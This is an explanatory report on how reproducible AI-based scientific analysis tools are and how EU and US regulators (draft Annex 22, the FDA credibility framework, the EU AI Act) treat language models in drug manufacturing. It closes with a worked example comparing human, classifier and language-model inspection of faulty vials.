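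A faulty tool makes the same error every time it runs. The first version of the photoluminescence tool used the wrong peak shape and measured the wrong kind of intensity, and rerunning it would have given the same numbers. The developers found these mistakes only because the student knew her method and could check the output. If her method has a flaw, everyone who uses the tool will repeat it.

A tool that works reliably in one laboratory can also be hard to use elsewhere. The student's original files open only in licensed software on one workstation, and the microscopy tool contains the calibration of one microscope. Another laboratory would need exported data and a version of the code that runs without the licensed program.

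The biggest drawback of fixed tools is that they cannot handle tasks nobody foresaw. If a new material produces a kind of spectrum the tool doesn't cover, either the system has to refuse the task or the model has to write new code, which brings back the variation. Strickland and colleagues expect this to be most common in frontier research, where scientists also need flexibility most. They suggest letting models draft new tools that must pass the same automatic checks as human-written ones. It is still unknown whether a system can also run freely generated code without losing its guarantees.

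A reproducible workflow can still allow some flexibility. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that writes a research plan, builds the tools for it, and then runs the analysis. People can inspect the plan and the tools before the agent uses them. A laboratory could explore a new kind of data this way and fix the method once it works. It should then apply the method to new measurements, because if it chose the analysis for giving a welcome result on the old measurements, every rerun on them will repeat that result.

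## What do regulators require of models used in regulated science?

A university laboratory can mostly decide for itself how consistent its models need to be, but a drug company has to convince inspectors, who can stop it from selling a product. European and American regulators have both drafted rules for AI in this work. In these drafts, European regulators would require determinism in critical uses, while American regulators ask for evidence that a model performs well enough for its intended use.

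### What validation means

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules that medicine makers follow to control the quality of every batch. They require a company to validate any computer system that could affect quality, which means documenting evidence that the system does what the company intends, every time. Klimas's *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output* lists the usual steps: the company writes down its requirements, assesses the risks, tests the system and keeps records that link each test to a requirement. Once the system is in use, the company reviews every change and decides whether to test again.

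Validation does not always require identical results. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that companies already validate biological tests whose results naturally vary, by setting limits on the variation and monitoring it. The validation evidence stays useful as long as the system in use remains close enough to the one the company tested. This is hard to establish for a hosted language model, because its output varies and the provider can change the model without notice.

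### The EU's draft Annex 22

In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a new part of the EU's GMP rules that deals with AI. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of inspectorates. According to the Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the aim is to support innovation while protecting product quality and patients.

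PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* sets its strictest rules for critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models in these uses have to be static, so they can't keep learning while in operation, and deterministic. The draft adds that companies should not use generative AI or language models for critical uses.

This exclusion doesn't quite follow from the other two conditions, although the draft presents it as a consequence of them. A company could meet both conditions by running an open-weight language model with frozen weights on a deterministic server, but the draft would still exclude the model because it is a language model.

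Models that meet the conditions must still pass tests of correctness. Before testing, the company describes the intended use and the full range of inputs, including rare ones, and sets acceptance criteria. These can't allow the model to do worse than the existing process. Drapeau notes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human process, so they would have to do that first.

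Nobody may use the test data to develop the model. During testing, the system should record the model's confidence in each result where applicable, and the company should consider having the model answer "undecided" when its confidence is very low. After approval, the company monitors the model's performance and inputs, and has to justify any decision not to retest the model after a change.

### Reasons for the exclusion

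ISPE's *Innovation and Regulation*, an article about the Danish Medicines Agency's views on AI, cautions that language models can confidently state false information and that their training encourages them to answer even when they lack the information. Making a model deterministic would not solve either problem, because both concern correctness.

Drapeau identifies four of the draft's controls that are hard to apply to language models:

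| Control | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|
| Test data must be separate from training data | The user usually can't inspect the training data, which may include the test cases |
| The company reviews what led to each decision | The model's explanation may not describe how it reached the answer |
| Low confidence should lead to "undecided" | A high token probability does not mean that a statement is true |
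| The company controls changes to the model | A provider may change a hosted model unseen |

The fourth difficulty is a reason to avoid some hosted services rather than language models in general, since a company can archive an open-weight model. The first three remain even if the model is frozen and deterministic, so they are stronger reasons for the exclusion than variation between runs.

### Objections from industry

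The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that one of the main objections was to banning particular technologies. Many respondents wanted requirements that depend on the intended use, its risks and the safeguards around it.

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) argued that the exclusion would hold back innovation. ISPE (2025) also objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, because risk is a matter of degree and the draft does not define "direct impact". Cautious companies might treat almost everything as critical. ISPE asked for several levels of risk, like those in the US proposal.

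Klimas, writing on ISPE's blog, compares probabilistic models with human inspectors, who miss some defective vials and may reject a vial one day but accept it the next. Companies manage this through Knapp testing, in which inspectors examine the same set of vials repeatedly to establish how often they reject each one. A machine can take over the inspection if it does at least as well. Klimas proposes qualifying probabilistic AI in the same way and repeating the test periodically.

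This is a good argument against requiring determinism for its own sake, but a faulty model update could affect every factory that uses the model, whereas a tired inspector affects one shift. Klimas acknowledges that AI failures can be more abrupt and systemic, and accepts that some uses, such as irreversible decisions to release a batch, may have to stay off limits.

### What human review can and cannot catch

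The draft allows language models in non-critical uses if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose. In critical uses, a company may test a permitted model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it then has to monitor that person's training and performance. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output.

Even careful review can miss a consistent error. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (November 2026), the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the company compared several months of results, it found that the tool had never rated an incident at one site as high-risk, although some should have been.

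The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a low or medium rating when it didn't find them. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

Drapeau suggests testing reviewers on specific errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. This would show whether they can catch known kinds of error, but it would not have exposed the pattern at the packaging site, which someone could find only by comparing many results at once.

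### Will the exclusion survive?

EMA's inspectors planned to give the European Commission a final text of Annex 22 in the last quarter of 2026, according to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026). On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft, so there is no final version to compare with the July 2025 wording.

The exclusion could still change. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said in an interview that the drafting group would decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact and risks instead of whether it is deterministic (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

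EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* include how well guardrails (safeguards around a model) can prevent or contain invented data, and how they can stay effective when the model changes. EMA also asked whether some critical decisions would remain unsuitable for these models under any combination of guardrails and human oversight. The workshop suggests EMA is seriously considering a change, but it does not commit the agency to one.

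### The FDA's credibility assessment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its own draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, in January 2025. It covers AI that produces information or data for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Hogan Lovells' *FDA unveils long-awaited guidance on AI use* explains that this includes AI used in manufacturing and in laboratory, animal and clinical studies, but not in drug discovery. Using a language model only to suggest new molecules would therefore fall outside the guidance.

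The FDA proposes to judge whether a model's output is credible for one stated purpose, called the context of use. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a process of seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including the model's role and any other evidence.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
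6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model that works alone carries more risk than one whose results a laboratory test confirms. If the evidence in step 7 is too weak, the company can collect more, add safeguards, give the model a smaller role or abandon it.

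The FDA's draft does not require models to be deterministic, but a model that gives different answers to the same question may not be credible enough for a high-risk use. The framework also addresses performance drift, according to Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*, so a good result before approval is not enough.

The FDA's guidance is also still a draft, according to its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In January 2026, the FDA and EMA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development, which Jones Day's *EMA and FDA Align on Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026) describes as a shared vision for the whole life of a medicine. The principles include a risk-based approach and a clear context of use, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice*. This is closer to the FDA's draft than to Annex 22.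 McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* notes that the principles are not formal guidance.

Existing manufacturing rules apply to work done with AI. Drapeau describes a warning letter that the FDA sent to Purolea Cosmetics Lab in April 2026. The company had used AI to write product specifications and production records, and its quality unit had not adequately reviewed them before they were put into use.

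### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a general law on AI, separate from the rules on medicines. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

Article 15 does not require determinism. A model that fails a different fifth of its tasks on each run, like Model B in the earlier example, has a consistent accuracy of 80%. Whether 80% is appropriate would depend on the use.

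Most scientific work falls outside this requirement. The high-risk category covers listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. Most uses of AI in developing and making medicines will not count as high-risk, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

The Act also exempts systems that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The European drug industry's federation supported this exemption, according to Cuatrecasas' *EFPIA Statement on the use of AI* (2024). A general chatbot does not qualify because a scientist uses it, since its developer did not make it solely for research. But analysing spectra with it would not normally be a high-risk use, so Article 15 would not apply anyway. A laboratory that turned its research model into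 a diagnostic product would lose the exemption.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

### One vial inspection under both drafts

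The two medicines regulators' drafts differ most in what they ask about variation:

| | EU draft Annex 22, critical uses | FDA draft |
|---|---|---|
| Can output vary for identical input? | No | Yes, if the evidence is good enough for the use |
| Can a company use a language model? | No | The draft does not rule it out |
| How good must the model be? | At least as good as the process it replaces | Adequate for the stated use and its risk |
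| Main weakness | Can exclude the better model | Harder to know beforehand how much evidence is enough |

Suppose a company wants to use a model to find faulty vials of an injectable medicine in photographs. Its human inspectors catch 90% of cracked vials and 70% of those containing stray particles. The company is considering a frozen, deterministic image classifier and a hosted language model that reads images but sometimes gives different answers for the same photograph. It tests both on 200 cracked vials and 200 containing particles, running the language model several times per photograph.

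| Share of faulty vials caught | Cracks | Particles | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human inspectors | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Image classifier | 99% | 62% | 80.5% |
| Language model, average of all runs | 97% | 85% | 91% |

Under draft Annex 22, the company could not use the language model for this task, although it catches the most faulty vials. The image classifier is deterministic, as the draft requires, and its overall result is slightly better than the inspectors'. But under the draft, companies should also divide the inputs into subgroups where applicable, such as types of defect. If the company sets a separate criterion for each defect, the classifier meets the one for cracks but not the one for particles. The classifier could check for cracks while people continued to look for particles.

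The classifier is guaranteed to repeat its decision only when it is given an identical photograph. A second photograph of the same vial may show a particle in a different position or a reflection that hides a crack. The company would need to photograph each test vial several times to find out how often the decision changes.

Under the FDA's approach, the company would first decide what role the model should have. If the model accepted or rejected vials on its own, its influence would be high, and an error could put glass into a patient's bloodstream. The company would need strong evidence, including results from enough test vials to detect rare failures and the rate at which the model rejects good vials. It would also need a plan for handling updates.

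The company could lower the risk by having the model examine only vials that people have already accepted, so that it could reject more vials but not reverse a human rejection. People miss 30% of vials with particles, and the model would miss 15% of those if its errors were independent of theirs, leaving 4.5% undetected. The real figure would probably be higher, because a particle that is hard for a person to see may also be hard for the model to detect. The company would therefore have to test the model on vials with particles that its inspectors had missed.
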